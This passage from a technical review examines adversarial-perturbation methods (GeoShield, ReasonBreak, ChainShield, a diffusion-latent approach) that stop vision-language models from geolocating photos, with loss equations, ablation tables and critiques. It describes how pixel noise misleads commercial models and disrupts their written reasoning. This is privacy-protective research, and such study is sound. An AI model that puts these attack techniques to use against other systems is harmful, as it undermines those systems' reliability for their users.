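GeoShield's third module deals with the resolution problem. In each round, it takes a random crop of the whole photo, as M-Attack does, and also cuts out smaller patches that already match the encoder's 224 by 224 pixel input size.

The two views shape the noise at different scales. A crop covering 70% of the area of a 640-pixel-square photo is about 535 pixels wide, so the software shrinks it by a factor of 2.4 before encoding. Noise that alternates from one pixel to the next mostly averages out in the shrinking, so the gradient favours coarser patterns. A patch needs no shrinking, so its gradient can shape the noise pixel by pixel, which is useful against a model that processes a large photo tile by tile.

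GeoShield averages the embeddings of the patches before it compares them with anything:

$$f_i^{\text{loc}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} f_i(x_{\text{patch},n}).$$

This average can change a lot while one patch, perhaps the one with the street sign, barely changes. Averaging the similarities of the separate patches would at least fully count the failure to change that patch.

The patches may also be too few for photos larger than those Liu and colleagues tested. One patch covers 12% of a photo of 640 by 640 pixels, so at one patch per round, the average pixel is covered about 25 times in 200 rounds. A patch covers only 0.4% of a phone photo of 4,032 by 3,024 pixels, so the average pixel is covered less than once in the same number of rounds. The protector would need far more patches or rounds to get the same fine noise.

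### The full loss

Write $x'=x+\delta$ for the perturbed photo, $f_i^{\text{glob}}$ for the embedding of the random crop, and $z_{\text{non},i}=g_i(T)$ for the embedding of the description. For $M$ encoders and $K$ boxes, GeoShield minimises

$$
\begin{aligned}
\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Big\{&\big[\cos(f_i^{\text{glob}}(x'),z_{\text{geo},i})+\cos(f_i^{\text{loc}}(x'),z_{\text{geo},i})\big]\\
&+\alpha\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[\cos(f_i^{\text{glob}}(x'),B_i^k)+\cos(f_i^{\text{loc}}(x'),B_i^k)\big]\\
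&-\beta\big[\cos(f_i^{\text{glob}}(x'),z_{\text{non},i})+\cos(f_i^{\text{loc}}(x'),z_{\text{non},i})\big]\Big\}
\end{aligned}
$$

while keeping every pixel change within $\epsilon$. The first line pushes the crop and the patches away from the estimated geographic part. The second pushes them away from each boxed object. The third has a minus sign, so minimising it pulls them towards the description without geography. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the second and third lines relative to the first.

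The second line sums over all the boxes without dividing by their number. A photo with ten boxes therefore gets ten times as many box terms as a photo with one, and the other two lines have less relative weight.

GeoShield also recomputes $z_{\text{geo}}$ in every round, using the current random crop instead of the whole photo. Liu and colleagues want the extra randomness because it helps the perturbation transfer. But the description does not change, so the method subtracts the tram even when it is outside the crop.

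### What each module contributes

Liu and colleagues removed the modules one at a time and measured the average distance between the models' guesses and the true locations. A larger distance means better protection.

| Version of GeoShield | GPT-4o (km) | GPT-4.1 (km) | o1 (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 7,564 | 6,868 | 6,780 |
| Without the feature separation | 4,481 | 4,229 | 4,307 |
| Without the object boxes | 7,046 | 6,578 | 5,840 |
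| Without the crops and patches | 4,932 | 4,261 | 4,629 |

The feature separation matters most. Removing it lowers the error by 36% to 41%, depending on the model. Removing the crops and patches lowers it by 32% to 38%, and on GPT-4.1 the two modules have nearly the same effect. How the noise is fitted to the photo's resolution therefore matters about as much as what it is aimed at. The ablation does not separate the effect of the random crops from that of the patches, and Li and colleagues had already found that cropping alone makes a large difference.

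The object boxes contribute much less, but they matter most for o1. Removing them lowers the average error by 940 km for o1, compared with 518 km for GPT-4o and 290 km for GPT-4.1. This fits the idea that reasoning models rely more on separate clues, but o1 was the only reasoning model tested, and an average error depends heavily on how many guesses land on the wrong continent.

Liu and colleagues also write that removing the feature separation does the most harm to the photo's meaning, which they measure by comparing captions of the original and protected photos. This is true of only one of their three scores. On the other two, removing the boxes does slightly more harm, and all the differences are tiny. ROUGE, for example, falls from 0.2923 for the complete method to 0.2915 without the separation and 0.2855 without the boxes. If the pull towards the description did much to preserve the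 content, removing it should have lowered the scores more. However, a weaker perturbation also damages the photo less, which may have hidden part of the effect.

### Does the subtraction isolate geography?

The ablation shows that the first module helps, but not that it helps by finding geography. Some algebra makes another explanation plausible. Suppose all embeddings have length 1, as is usual with CLIP, and write $u$ for the embedding of the original photo, $u'$ for that of the perturbed photo and $t$ for that of the description. Then

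$$\cos(u',\,u-t)=\frac{\cos(u',u)-\cos(u',t)}{\lVert u-t\rVert}.$$

Lowering the left side means making the perturbed photo less like the original and more like the description. The first line of the loss is therefore the ordinary untargeted loss plus a pull towards the text. The third line adds more of the same pull. Together they come to

$$\frac{1}{\lVert u-t\rVert}\cos(u',u)-\Big(\frac{1}{\lVert u-t\rVert}+\beta\Big)\cos(u',t),$$

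which contains no separate geographic term. Geography enters only through what the helper left out of the description.

The remainder is also suspiciously large. If a photo and a fitting caption have a cosine similarity of about 0.3, which is typical of CLIP, then $\lVert u-t\rVert=\sqrt{2-2\cdot 0.3}\approx 1.18$, so the supposed geographic part is longer than the whole embedding it came from. Its cosine similarity to the description is −0.59, but it would be about 0 if the geographic part and the description were separate components. Removing only the component of $u$ along $t$ would bring this similarity to 0, but it would leave 91% of the squared length, so nearly everything in the photo would still count as geography.

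### The gap between pictures and captions

Fitting captions score so low partly because CLIP puts pictures and texts in different regions of its embedding space, which researchers call the modality gap. *Mind the Gap* (2022) shows 2D maps of CLIP embeddings in which pictures stay apart from their own captions, even with the normalisation layers switched off. The researchers also trained four small CLIP-style models with embeddings of 64 to 512 numbers, and the distance between pictures and texts stayed at about 0.35. *Mitigate the Gap* (2024) also reports that each kind of input fills its own small part of the space.

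Researchers disagree about what causes the modality gap, though GeoShield only requires that the gap exists. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) attributes it to the contrastive loss used to train CLIP, combined with the high dimension of the embedding space. Other researchers attribute it to random initialization, according to the overview in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026).

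Split each embedding into the average for its kind and an individual remainder, so that $u=m_{\text{image}}+a$ and $t=m_{\text{text}}+b$. The subtraction then gives

$$u-t=(m_{\text{image}}-m_{\text{text}})+(a-b).$$

The first bracket is the same for every photo, so it can't help distinguish Lisbon from Helsinki. The second contains geography, along with everything else that the helper's description omits or that CLIP represents differently in pictures and in words. Lighting, camera angle and the colour of a parked car all end up in the "geographic" part.

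*Mining Fine-Grained Image-Text Alignment for Zero-Shot Captioning via Text-Only Training* (2024) subtracted text embeddings from image embeddings for ordinary picture–caption pairs and found that the differences follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). So a large remainder is normal for CLIP, whether or not someone has deliberately kept geography out of the caption. The same study narrowed the gap by mixing embeddings of parts of a picture into the embedding of the whole picture. GeoShield computes patch embeddings too, but it subtracts the description's embedding from the embedding of a single crop.

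The gap could be corrected before subtracting, but no known correction is certain to help. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) trained a linear map for the text embeddings, which moved the average text closer to the average picture on three datasets and slightly further away on a fourth. According to *Mitigate the Gap*, shifting all the embeddings can distort the distances between pictures and texts that don't belong together. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) reports that a smaller gap does not always improve results on other tasks.

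A simpler way would be to have the helper write two descriptions, one with the location and one without, and subtract one text embedding from the other. Both embeddings lie in the same region, so the constant offset cancels. The result would still be a direction among text embeddings, and it might not represent the same difference among image embeddings.

GeoShield may still work, since pushing a photo away from its original embedding and towards a bland description may be a good way to hide a location, but the ablation does not support the explanation. A fair test would replace $z_{\text{geo}}$ with the plain photo embedding $u$, keep the boxes, crops, patches and description, and adjust the weights. The untargeted version of M-Attack is the closest published comparison. It protected less well than GeoShield, but it also lacks the boxes and patches, which could explain the difference.

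One could also test the split directly by training a small classifier on $z_{\text{geo}}$. It could probably identify the country, but that would prove little, because $z_{\text{geo}}$ contains the whole photo embedding. A better test is whether a classifier could also identify the weather or detect cars in the street. If it could, the subtraction has not separated anything. Training the country classifier on the embedding of the description would show how much geographic information the helper left in the description.

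### What later researchers found

Two groups have since run GeoShield for comparison with their own methods, and both found weaker protection than Liu and colleagues did.

*Hiding in Plain Sight* reports that GPT-4.1 had an average error of 551 km on Street View photos protected with GeoShield, compared with 6,868 km in the original ablation. The 551 km figure can't be a plain average, because 16% of the guesses were more than 2,500 km off, and the average would be at least 646 km even if every guess had the smallest error its distance band allows. The calculation must have left out some of the worst guesses. Country-level accuracy is a safer comparison, but it also differs widely between the tests. GPT-4.1 placed 59.6% of the protected photos within 750 km, against 20.9% in Liu and colleagues' test. The newer test used only about 100 photos, but that gives a standard error of about 5 percentage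 points, so chance can't explain a gap of almost 39 points.

Wu and colleagues tested GeoShield on a larger set of photos and newer models. They used 100 rounds, half the number that Liu and colleagues give, and GPT-5-mini as the helper. They left out photos dominated by a world-famous landmark. Averaged over eleven combinations of model and questioning method, the models named the right city for 41.2% of the unprotected photos and 19.7% of the protected ones.

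Their comparison with M-Attack is more informative, because they gave M-Attack target photos from other locations in the same dataset instead of random everyday scenes. This is close to the fairer test that the original comparison lacked. M-Attack reduced city-level accuracy to 24.5%, so GeoShield still did better, but not by much. On GPT-4o and Street View photos, Liu and colleagues had reported that accuracy fell from 17.7% on clean photos to 2.9% with GeoShield and 9.1% with M-Attack. A targeted attack with sensible targets is evidently not "fundamentally incompatible" with hiding a location. The newer models and smaller number of rounds may also have narrowed GeoShield's lead.

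Wu and colleagues also measured how far the perturbations move a photo in CLIP's embedding space. Protected photos had an average similarity to their originals of 0.77 with M-Attack and 0.42 with GeoShield. The loss lowers this similarity by design, so a low score partly just confirms that the optimisation worked, and their conclusion that GeoShield fundamentally alters the meaning of the picture goes too far. Two human raters judged that GeoShield preserved the content about as well as M-Attack did (3.68 out of 5 for GeoShield, 3.77 for M-Attack). Still, a method that removed only the geographic part of an embedding should not need to move it that far.

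GeoCloak, the method Wu and colleagues propose, mainly edits visible clues but can also add a perturbation, which reuses GeoShield's components without the subtraction. In each round, GeoCloak randomly picks either the whole photo or one of the boxed clues and pushes the perturbed photo away from it. It can also pull the photo towards a description without geography. A language model decides whether to use this pull and how strongly, and makes the description more detailed if the photo has changed too much or more generic if the location still shows.

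GeoCloak's perturbation on its own reduced city-level accuracy on Im2GPS3k from 24.1% to 15.4%, while GeoShield reduced it to 8.1%. This difference does not show that the subtraction helps, because GeoCloak rejects any change that brings the CLIP similarity below 0.85, while GeoShield's photos average about half that. This suggests that much of GeoShield's protection depends on moving the embedding a long way, whatever the direction.

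*Hiding in Plain Sight* raises a more basic objection, that CLIP is a poor guide to the spatial and contextual clues commercial models use to work out a location. It replaces CLIP with GeoCLIP, a related model that matches pictures with GPS coordinates. GeoCLIP gives each place its own embedding, so there is no need to estimate the geographic part of a photo by subtracting a description. For example, one can directly measure how close a photo's embedding is to Lisbon's and push it towards Helsinki's.

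## Aiming at the clues in the model's chain of reasoning: ReasonBreak

GeoShield treats location as information in a photo's embedding, whereas ReasonBreak, which Zhang and colleagues published in December 2025, starts from the model's written reasoning. An ordinary image classifier maps a picture straight to a label, so an attack succeeds once it pushes the embedding over the border between two labels. A reasoning model goes through several steps. Each step depends on clues, which Zhang and colleagues call conceptual dependency, and on the earlier steps, which they call sequential dependency. They argue that these dependencies make the chain brittle, because an early error carries over into every later step.

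A photo of a London street might show a red double-decker bus. If the noise makes the model mistake the bus for one from Hong Kong, where red double-deckers also run, the model should go on to look for the street in Hong Kong. A protector would then need to add noise only to the bus.

### A list of clues with boxes

The method requires information about which clues a photo contains and where they are. To train it, Zhang and colleagues built GeoPrivacy-6K, a set of 6,341 images that measure at least 2,048 pixels on one side. The images come from three existing collections: HoliCity (city scenes), Aesthetic-4K (mixed scenes) and LHQ (landscapes). The set contains 2,824 images of natural landscapes, 1,533 of urban architecture and 1,984 of mixed scenes.

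QwenVL 2.5 72B, an open vision-language model from Alibaba, annotated the images in three passes. It first discarded pictures that show no real place, such as abstract patterns and studio portraits. It then sorted each scene into three nested categories, for example a built environment, a city and a residential district, and noted the plants, building materials and weather. In the last pass it wrote a chain of reasoning from the continent down to the local spot. Each step names a clue in five to ten words and gives it a square box and a confidence score. For the London street, the chain looks like this:

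| Step | Clue | Centre of the box | Size of the box | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | European-style urban infrastructure | middle of the photo | whole photo | 0.90 |
| 2 | Red double-decker bus (UK icon) | 70% across, 45% down | 10% | 0.95 |
| 3 | London-specific road markings | 50% across, 60% down | 20% | 0.90 |
| 4 | "Achilles Way" street sign | 75% across, 50% down | 5% | 0.95 |

Zhang and colleagues wanted the annotations to describe visual features without naming specific places, because QwenVL might get the places wrong. However, their own examples name London, the UK and, for a mountain photo, Kangchenjunga. The dataset records clues instead of coordinates, so a wrong place name would go unnoticed. In the dataset, 53.2% of the images are rated hard to locate, but that rating reflects only QwenVL's own confidence.

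Protecting a new photo requires the same kind of clue list. Zhang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to make it, so the unprotected photo goes to Google first, much as GeoShield's goes to OpenAI. Gemini 2.5 Pro is also one of the seven models they tested the protection on, so in that test the defence used a clue list made by the model it was trying to mislead.

### Blocks and the choice of a distant embedding

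ReasonBreak cuts the photo into a grid of blocks and scales each block to the 224 by 224 pixels that CLIP takes. For a photo of width $W$ and height $H$, it picks the grid of $m$ by $n$ blocks whose shape comes closest to the photo's:

$$(m^*,n^*)=\arg\min_{(m,n)}\left|\frac{W}{H}-\frac{m}{n}\right|,\qquad mn\le 64 .$$

For a phone photo of 4,032 by 3,024 pixels, grids of 4 by 3 and 8 by 6 fit equally well, and the rule as printed does not determine which to use. With the 8 by 6 grid, each noise value covers about 5 pixels of the photo, compared with about 240 for a general attack.

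Each block then receives the clues whose boxes overlap it, and a block that overlaps no box receives all the clues in the photo. Suppose the London photo has the same 4:3 shape and 48 blocks. The block in the sixth column and third row overlaps the boxes of the infrastructure, the bus and the street sign, so it receives those three clues.

Next, ReasonBreak searches a bank of image embeddings, made from the pictures in GeoPrivacy-6K, for one that lies far from every clue in the block. For the clue set $\mathcal{C}_k$ of block $k$ and the bank $\mathcal{E}$, it selects

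$$e^k_{\text{prior}}=\arg\min_{e\in\mathcal{E}}\ \max_{c\in\mathcal{C}_k}\cos\big(\psi_t(c),e\big),$$

where $\psi_t$ is CLIP's text encoder. In words, it scores each candidate by the clue it resembles most and picks the candidate with the lowest score. This is a minimax choice. With invented similarities for three candidate pictures, it works as follows:

| Clue | Snowy peak | Red barn | Village lane |
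|---|---|---|---|
| Urban infrastructure | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Red bus | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Street sign | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Highest | **0.15** | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Average | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

The minimax rule picks the snowy peak. A rule that minimised the average would pick the red barn, which is very different from the sign and the infrastructure but still resembles the bus.

This step compares texts with pictures, so the modality gap affects it too, though less than it affects GeoShield. The gap shifts a clue's similarity to every candidate picture by the same amount, so with only one clue it cannot change which candidate is chosen. When there are several clues, one whose text lies closer to pictures in general will more often set the maximum, and the step then mostly picks a picture unlike that clue.

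### From the embedding to the noise

Unlike the targets in the earlier attacks, the snowy peak is never compared with the photo in the loss. ReasonBreak feeds the peak's embedding to a decoder, a small neural network that turns a list of numbers into a picture. The decoder spreads the embedding over a grid of 14 by 14 cells and doubles the grid's width and height four times to produce noise of 224 by 224 pixels. The method adds this noise to the block, limits every change to the budget $\epsilon$, and puts the blocks back together.

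Zhang and colleagues trained the decoder to lower the similarity between each block $B_k$ and its perturbed version $B'_k$, averaged over $N$ blocks and a set $\mathcal{S}$ of four CLIP encoders:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{s\in\mathcal{S}}\left[\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\cos\big(\psi_s(B_k),\psi_s(B'_k)\big)\right].$$

This loss is untargeted and computed block by block. The clues affect the result only by determining which embedding the decoder receives, since the loss itself contains no clue, reasoning step or location.

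Training took six and a half hours on one GPU, but the decoder started from the weights of AnyAttack's network, which takes about a week to train on three GPUs.

The decoder never receives the block, so two blocks with the same clues get the same noise. In the London photo, 40 of the 48 blocks overlap only the box for "European-style urban infrastructure" and would all get the same pattern. The other eight would share three other patterns. An attack that follows the gradient for each photo can exploit the contents of each block, but ReasonBreak gives this up for speed.

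ReasonBreak applies noise with the same limit to every block of the image, including the sky, although Zhang and colleagues write that it focuses its budget on the weak points of the chain of reasoning.

As printed, the algorithm adds noise to the shrunken blocks and reassembles the photo from them. If the code does the same, a 12-megapixel phone photo with 48 blocks falls to about 2.4 megapixels of detail before the method enlarges it again. This loss alone could make distant lettering unreadable. Running the same steps with the noise set to zero would show how much of the protection comes from the lost detail.

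### The ablations

Zhang and colleagues express protection as the privacy protection rate, the percentage by which a perturbation cuts the number of correct answers:

$$\text{PPR}=\frac{N_{\text{orig}}-N_{\text{adv}}}{N_{\text{orig}}}\times 100\% .$$

To test whether the minimax choice matters, they gave the decoder the block's own embedding instead. They ran this comparison on InternVL 3.0 72B, an open model, with the DoxBench photos from California and a budget of 16/255.

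| Input to the decoder | State | Metropolitan area | Census tract | Census block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding far from the clues | 10.8% | 0.0% | 33.3% | 58.3% |
| The block's own embedding | 9.3% | 0.0% | 26.7% | 33.3% |

The 25-point gain at street level is the largest in the table and the least certain. The paper doesn't report counts, but 58.3% and 33.3% match 7 and 4 photos out of 12, and the tract figures match 10 and 8 out of 30. If these are the counts, the minimax choice protected three more photos at street level and two more at neighbourhood level.

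The comparison may also be unfair. AnyAttack's decoder learned to turn a picture's embedding into noise that makes other images resemble that picture. Starting from those weights, a decoder given the snowy peak's embedding probably pushes the block towards a snowy peak. Given the block's own embedding, it would start by pushing the block towards itself, which protects nothing. Two passes through the training data may not have fully undone this tendency. The ablation therefore suggests that a distant embedding works better than the block's own, but it doesn't show that the clues have to determine the choice. A random picture from the bank would have been a better control.

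The other ablation varied the maximum number of image blocks. Protection at the tract and census-block levels was low with up to 4 blocks, highest between 16 and 64, and fell sharply beyond 64. Protection at the state and metropolitan levels held up comparatively well with few blocks. Zhang and colleagues say protection weakens at the extremes because a large block mixes different clues, such as a shop sign and the style of the building behind it, while very small blocks cut a landmark into meaningless pieces.

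Image resolution could produce the same curve. By default, InternVL models cut a large photo into at most 12 tiles of 448 by 448 pixels, so they shrink a 4:3 photo to 1,792 by 1,344 pixels. An 8 by 6 grid of 224-pixel square blocks has the same size. With fewer blocks, the noise is coarser than the model's input. With more, it is finer and partly averages out when the model shrinks the photo. If Zhang and colleagues kept the default, a limit of 64 blocks is nearly ideal for this model whatever the blocks contain. Repeating the test on a model with a different tile size would separate the two explanations.

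### When less noise protects more

On InternVL, ReasonBreak protected photos substantially better at the tract and census-block levels with a budget of 8/255 than with 16/255. Zhang and colleagues did not find this with AnyAttack or M-Attack. In some other cases, the model located more photos correctly with the noise than without it, which makes the protection rate negative. Their main table lists these negative rates as zero.

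They interpret the results in two ways that do not fit together well. In the main text, they take the inverted scaling as a sign of a mechanism specific to reasoning models and of a basic difference between attacking perception and attacking reasoning. In the appendix, they attribute it to randomness in the language model and its sensitivity to trivial changes. For example, InternVL placed one photo at an address in San Francisco, but when they added a single line break to the end of the prompt, it answered with an address in Oakland. They had set the temperature to 0, which should make the output as repeatable as possible.

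The appendix is more convincing. If a line break can move an answer across the bay, so can any kind of noise. With about a dozen photos at street level, two or three chance changes shift the protection rate by 17 to 25 points. The rate is also a net figure. If the model located 12 photos correctly, and the noise then makes it miss 5 of them but find 3 others, the rate is 2/12, or 17%, which doesn't show that 3 people's photos became easier to locate.

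Image damage other than adversarial noise can also improve a model's answers. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) refers to a known "visual quality paradox", in which mild corruption such as blur or compression sometimes raises a model's accuracy. It therefore tracks answers over increasing levels of damage, to separate unstable changes from lasting ones. ReasonBreak has results at only two budgets. Asking each question several times about the unprotected photos would show how much the count varies when the photos stay the same.

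### A chain or a vote

ReasonBreak's argument assumes that a model needs every link. It could also treat the clues as votes and choose the place that most of them support. Suppose a photo has five clues, and the model reads each one correctly 95% of the time in the clean photo and 80% of the time under noise. If the answer depends on all five in sequence, the chance of a correct answer falls from

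$$0.95^5\approx 77\%\quad\text{to}\quad 0.8^5\approx 33\% .$$

If the model needs any three of the five, the chance falls from 99.9% to 94.2%. The same noise gives a protection rate of about 58% for the chain and 6% for the vote.

Untargeted noise is especially weak against a vote because the misread clues point to different places. If one points to Hong Kong and another to Malta, two correct clues are enough to win. In this example, at least two of the five clues are correct 99.3% of the time. Noise that made every misread clue point to Helsinki would be harder to outvote.

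These figures assume independent errors, but one perturbation covers the whole photo and passes through a single encoder, so the clues may well fail together. If the noise corrupted either all five clues or none, the vote would protect the model no better than the chain.

Sometimes a single clue is enough to locate a photo. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a small floor sign in Khmer script places a photo in Cambodia. They find that such clues are often inconspicuous and call this the visual-geolocation asymmetry. GeoCloak ranks each clue by how precisely it places the photo, and it gives the Khmer sign the maximum score of 1.0. ReasonBreak doesn't rank clues, so the sign's block gets the same budget as the floor beside it. ReasonBreak also fails completely on legible place names.

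InternVL's answers don't follow the predicted cascade. In a chain that runs from large to small, an early error should first produce a wrong state or metropolitan area and then a wrong street. But the rate was 0.0% for metropolitan areas and 58.3% for census blocks, so most photos that lost their street must have kept their city, and the error came late. The loss of small details would explain this without any spreading error. The three models from Alibaba's Qwen family lost the state more often than the neighbourhood, which fits an early error better, although the photos that were precisely located to begin with probably also had the clearest clues.

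### What happens to the written reasoning

Zhang and colleagues count wrong answers and report no measure of the chain of reasoning itself, so the claim that the noise breaks the reasoning is an inference. The noise could instead be disrupting perception, since a model that misreads a sign and then reasons flawlessly from the misreading also gives a wrong answer.

An older paper, *Stop Reasoning! When Multimodal LLM with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Meets Adversarial Image* (2024), did examine the written steps. Wang, Han and colleagues attacked three open models with full access to their gradients. The loss in their first attack covered only the letter of a multiple-choice answer. When this attack succeeded, the reasoning had also changed in 100% of cases on MiniGPT-4, 98% on LLaVA and 84% on OpenFlamingo. In one example, the model mistook a panda's black eye patches for sunglasses and described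 a monkey, and its later steps followed coherently from that mistake.

They also attacked the reasoning directly by adding a loss term that pushes the written steps away from the original ones. Another attack made the model skip the reasoning and answer at once. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that remained on A-OKVQA, a set of common-sense questions about pictures.

| Model | No reasoning, attack on the answer | Reasoning, attack on the answer | Reasoning, attack on answer and steps | Reasoning, attack that suppresses it |
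|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 (7B) | 0.8 | 16.1 | 29.1 | 2.9 |
| OpenFlamingo | 3.5 | 11.1 | 10.8 | 5.0 |
| LLaVA | 0.7 | 36.2 | 21.9 | 12.0 |

In Wang and colleagues' tests, models that reasoned were harder to mislead, and the best attack on them was to stop them from reasoning. If chains of reasoning were as brittle as ReasonBreak's argument assumes, these models should have been easier to mislead. However, the tests used only questions that each model had answered correctly with reasoning, which favours the reasoning models. Adding the reasoning steps to the attack's loss made the attack much stronger on LLaVA but weaker on MiniGPT-4.

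However, extra reasoning does not reliably help newer models, as Nie and colleagues found with GPT-5.5. When Zhao and colleagues tested M-Attack-V2 on o3, the model detected suspicious artefacts in some pictures, but its final answer followed the content of the target picture. Ordinary image damage gives a similar result. In *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026), models tuned for reasoning lost about the same share of their accuracy across eight benchmarks as the models they came from. These results suggest that the errors arise in the encoder and that reasoning mostly does not correct them.

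Work that altered the text gives better support for sequential dependency. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, made models begin their reasoning with a wrong statement about the picture. Accuracy dropped substantially in five open models based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It dropped less in o3, o4-mini and two Gemini models, which sometimes identified the conflict and corrected the error. Adding "But I think" after the false start recovered much of the lost accuracy. The most resistant open models often gave answers that differed from the conclusions in their reasoning, so disrupting the written chain would not have spoiled their answers.

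An early mistake can persist partly because models rely less on the picture as they write. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B at several points in its reasoning to see how well it could judge statements about the picture. Its score fell as the reasoning went on and ended near 0.5, the level of guessing. Most of the errors the paper examined in Vision-R1, a reasoning model, were errors of perception. In a long chain, such a model would have little chance of correcting its first impression of the bus.

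Corrupting an embedding does not guarantee that the model will make a mistake. *Corrupted but Correct* (2026) perturbed 200 everyday photos and used the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate layers into words, to follow the damage through the encoder and the language model. In some cases the answer stayed the same even though the internal representation of the image was corrupted. ReasonBreak's loss measures only the corruption of embeddings, so the model can still answer correctly when the loss is low.

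Chains that reach the right answer seem to depend more on the image than those that go wrong. *Reflection Anchors for Propagation-Aware Visual Retention in Long-Chain Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) measured this on 500 questions by keeping the written steps fixed and disturbing the image. Masking the whole image gave a dependence score of 0.100 for correct chains and 0.077 for incorrect ones. Random noise barely affected either kind, with scores of 0.029 and 0.026.

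Some models reason partly in internal numbers instead of sentences, or by zooming in on and highlighting parts of a picture. Such models may leave no readable chain of reasoning. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a case in which these operations failed to recover the relevant evidence from a perturbed picture.

None of these experiments tested whether models can tell where a photo was taken, but their methods would work for that question. *MMErroR* (2026) sorts faulty reasoning into categories that include perception errors, such as misreading a symbol, and reasoning errors, such as an invalid inference. Sorting the reasoning chains that models write about photos protected with ReasonBreak in the same way would show which kind of error is most common. *VisualFLIP* (2026) uses pairs of pictures that differ in one detail that changes the correct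 answer. Two pictures of the same street with different signs would show whether the model depends on the sign at all.

The most direct test would swap the first reasoning steps a model writes about the clean photo with those it writes about the protected one, then have the model finish reasoning about each photo. If the steps from the protected photo mislead the model even when it sees the clean one, the error spreads through the chain, as Zhang and colleagues claim. If the model recovers, the noise works by corrupting each clue separately.

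### ChainShield: a shared target for every photo

A targeted perturbation makes a model's errors consistent with one another. In *From Privacy Chains to ChainShield*, Liu, Le and Carlsson (2025) used one to protect photos against open models to which they had full access. A "privacy chain" is a story that a stranger assembles from a model's answers about many photos, not the model's chain of thought. In one demonstration, the answers about a silver Bentley showed that it had stood on grass near people under an umbrella, had parked by the ocean, and had European plates.

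ChainShield uses PGD to push a photo's embedding towards that of a harmless picture, in most tests a group of sheep beside a brick building. It computes the gradient on the target model's own visual encoder, so the perturbation does not need to transfer from another model. The budget was 8/255 for four of the models and 16/255 for MiniGPT-4 and PaliGemma. Liu, Le and Carlsson tested six models on about 11,000 photos of celebrities, 1,500 of cars and 1,451 of tattoos, asking ten questions about each photo.

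The protection was nearly complete on some models and partial on others. One version of BLIP-2 named the celebrity in 50.3% of its answers about clean photos and in 0.1% after the perturbation. For LLaVA-1.6, the rate fell from 6.0% to 3.8%. Some questions were about where a person or car was, but the researchers counted only names, car brands, number plates and tattoo patterns as leaks, so the results provide little evidence about geolocation. When PaliGemma described a dragon tattoo as a sheep tattoo, they counted the answer as protected, although it still revealed that the man had a tattoo on his shoulder.

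A privacy chain resembles the vote more than the serial chain, since a stranger who loses one photo still has the others. If each of 20 protected photos of someone's street still had a 10% chance of giving the street away, the chance that at least one did would be

$$1-0.9^{20}\approx 88\% .$$

Photos of the same street share clues, so the real figure would differ, but a protection rate measured on single photos overstates the safety of someone who posts often.

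The perturbations transferred unevenly to other models. Those made for BLIP-2 cut leaks by 87% on another version of BLIP-2 and by 84% on MiniGPT-4, but by only 29% on LLaVA-1.6. Liu, Le and Carlsson attribute this to how similar the models' visual encoders are. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, a closed model, the same perturbations cut leaks in answers to general questions by 13.1% at a budget of 8/255, 26.9% at 16/255 and 44.7% at 24/255. They did not reduce leaks at any of the three budgets when the questions asked specifically about the celebrities. Liu, Le and Carlsson add that the larger budgets visibly degrade the photos.

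## Perturbing the image inside a diffusion model

GeoShield, ReasonBreak and ChainShield all add noise directly to a photo's pixels. *Hiding in Plain Sight*, published in September 2026 by Yining Wang and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai, instead passes the photo through an image generator and alters the generator's internal version of the picture. The method uses GeoCLIP, the model that matches pictures with GPS coordinates, to guide the change so that the altered picture resembles photos from another country. It does not limit how much a pixel can change, and relies on the generator, which has learned what real photos look like, to keep the result natural.

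### Adding noise and removing it

The generator is Stable Diffusion 2 Base, a diffusion model. In training, software adds random noise to a picture in many small steps until only noise remains, and a neural network learns to predict that noise. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and removes it step by step using the network's predictions.

Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed form of the picture, called the latent, which a decoder turns back into pixels. At the model's usual size of 512 by 512 pixels, a picture has 786,432 colour values and its latent has 16,384 numbers, so changing one number in the latent changes a patch of the picture.

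Write $z_0$ for the latent of the clean photo, $\epsilon$ for random noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ for a number that falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the steps go on. After $t$ steps of noise the latent is

$$z_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon .$$

The original way of removing the noise adds some fresh randomness at every step. The denoising diffusion implicit model (DDIM) leaves this out. It first uses the predicted noise $\epsilon_\theta$ to estimate the clean latent, then puts back a smaller amount of the same noise:

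$$\hat z_0=\frac{z_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}},\qquad z_{t-1}=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat z_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\epsilon_\theta .$$

For a single number with $z_t=1.0$, a predicted noise of 0.5, $\bar\alpha_t=0.36$ and $\bar\alpha_{t-1}=0.64$, the estimate is $(1.0-0.8\cdot0.5)/0.6=1$, and the next value is $0.8\cdot1+0.6\cdot0.5=1.1$. *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2026) explains that the starting latent fully determines the final picture because no step is random.

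The same formula also works in reverse. Starting from 1.1 with the same predicted noise, it gives 1.0 again. This process, called DDIM inversion, turns an existing photo into a noisy latent. According to *DIA* (2025), denoising that latent recovers the original image. In practice the match is close, not exact, because the network should predict the noise from $z_t$, but the inversion has not computed $z_t$ yet and has to use $z_{t-1}$.

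### Shifting the latent towards a false location

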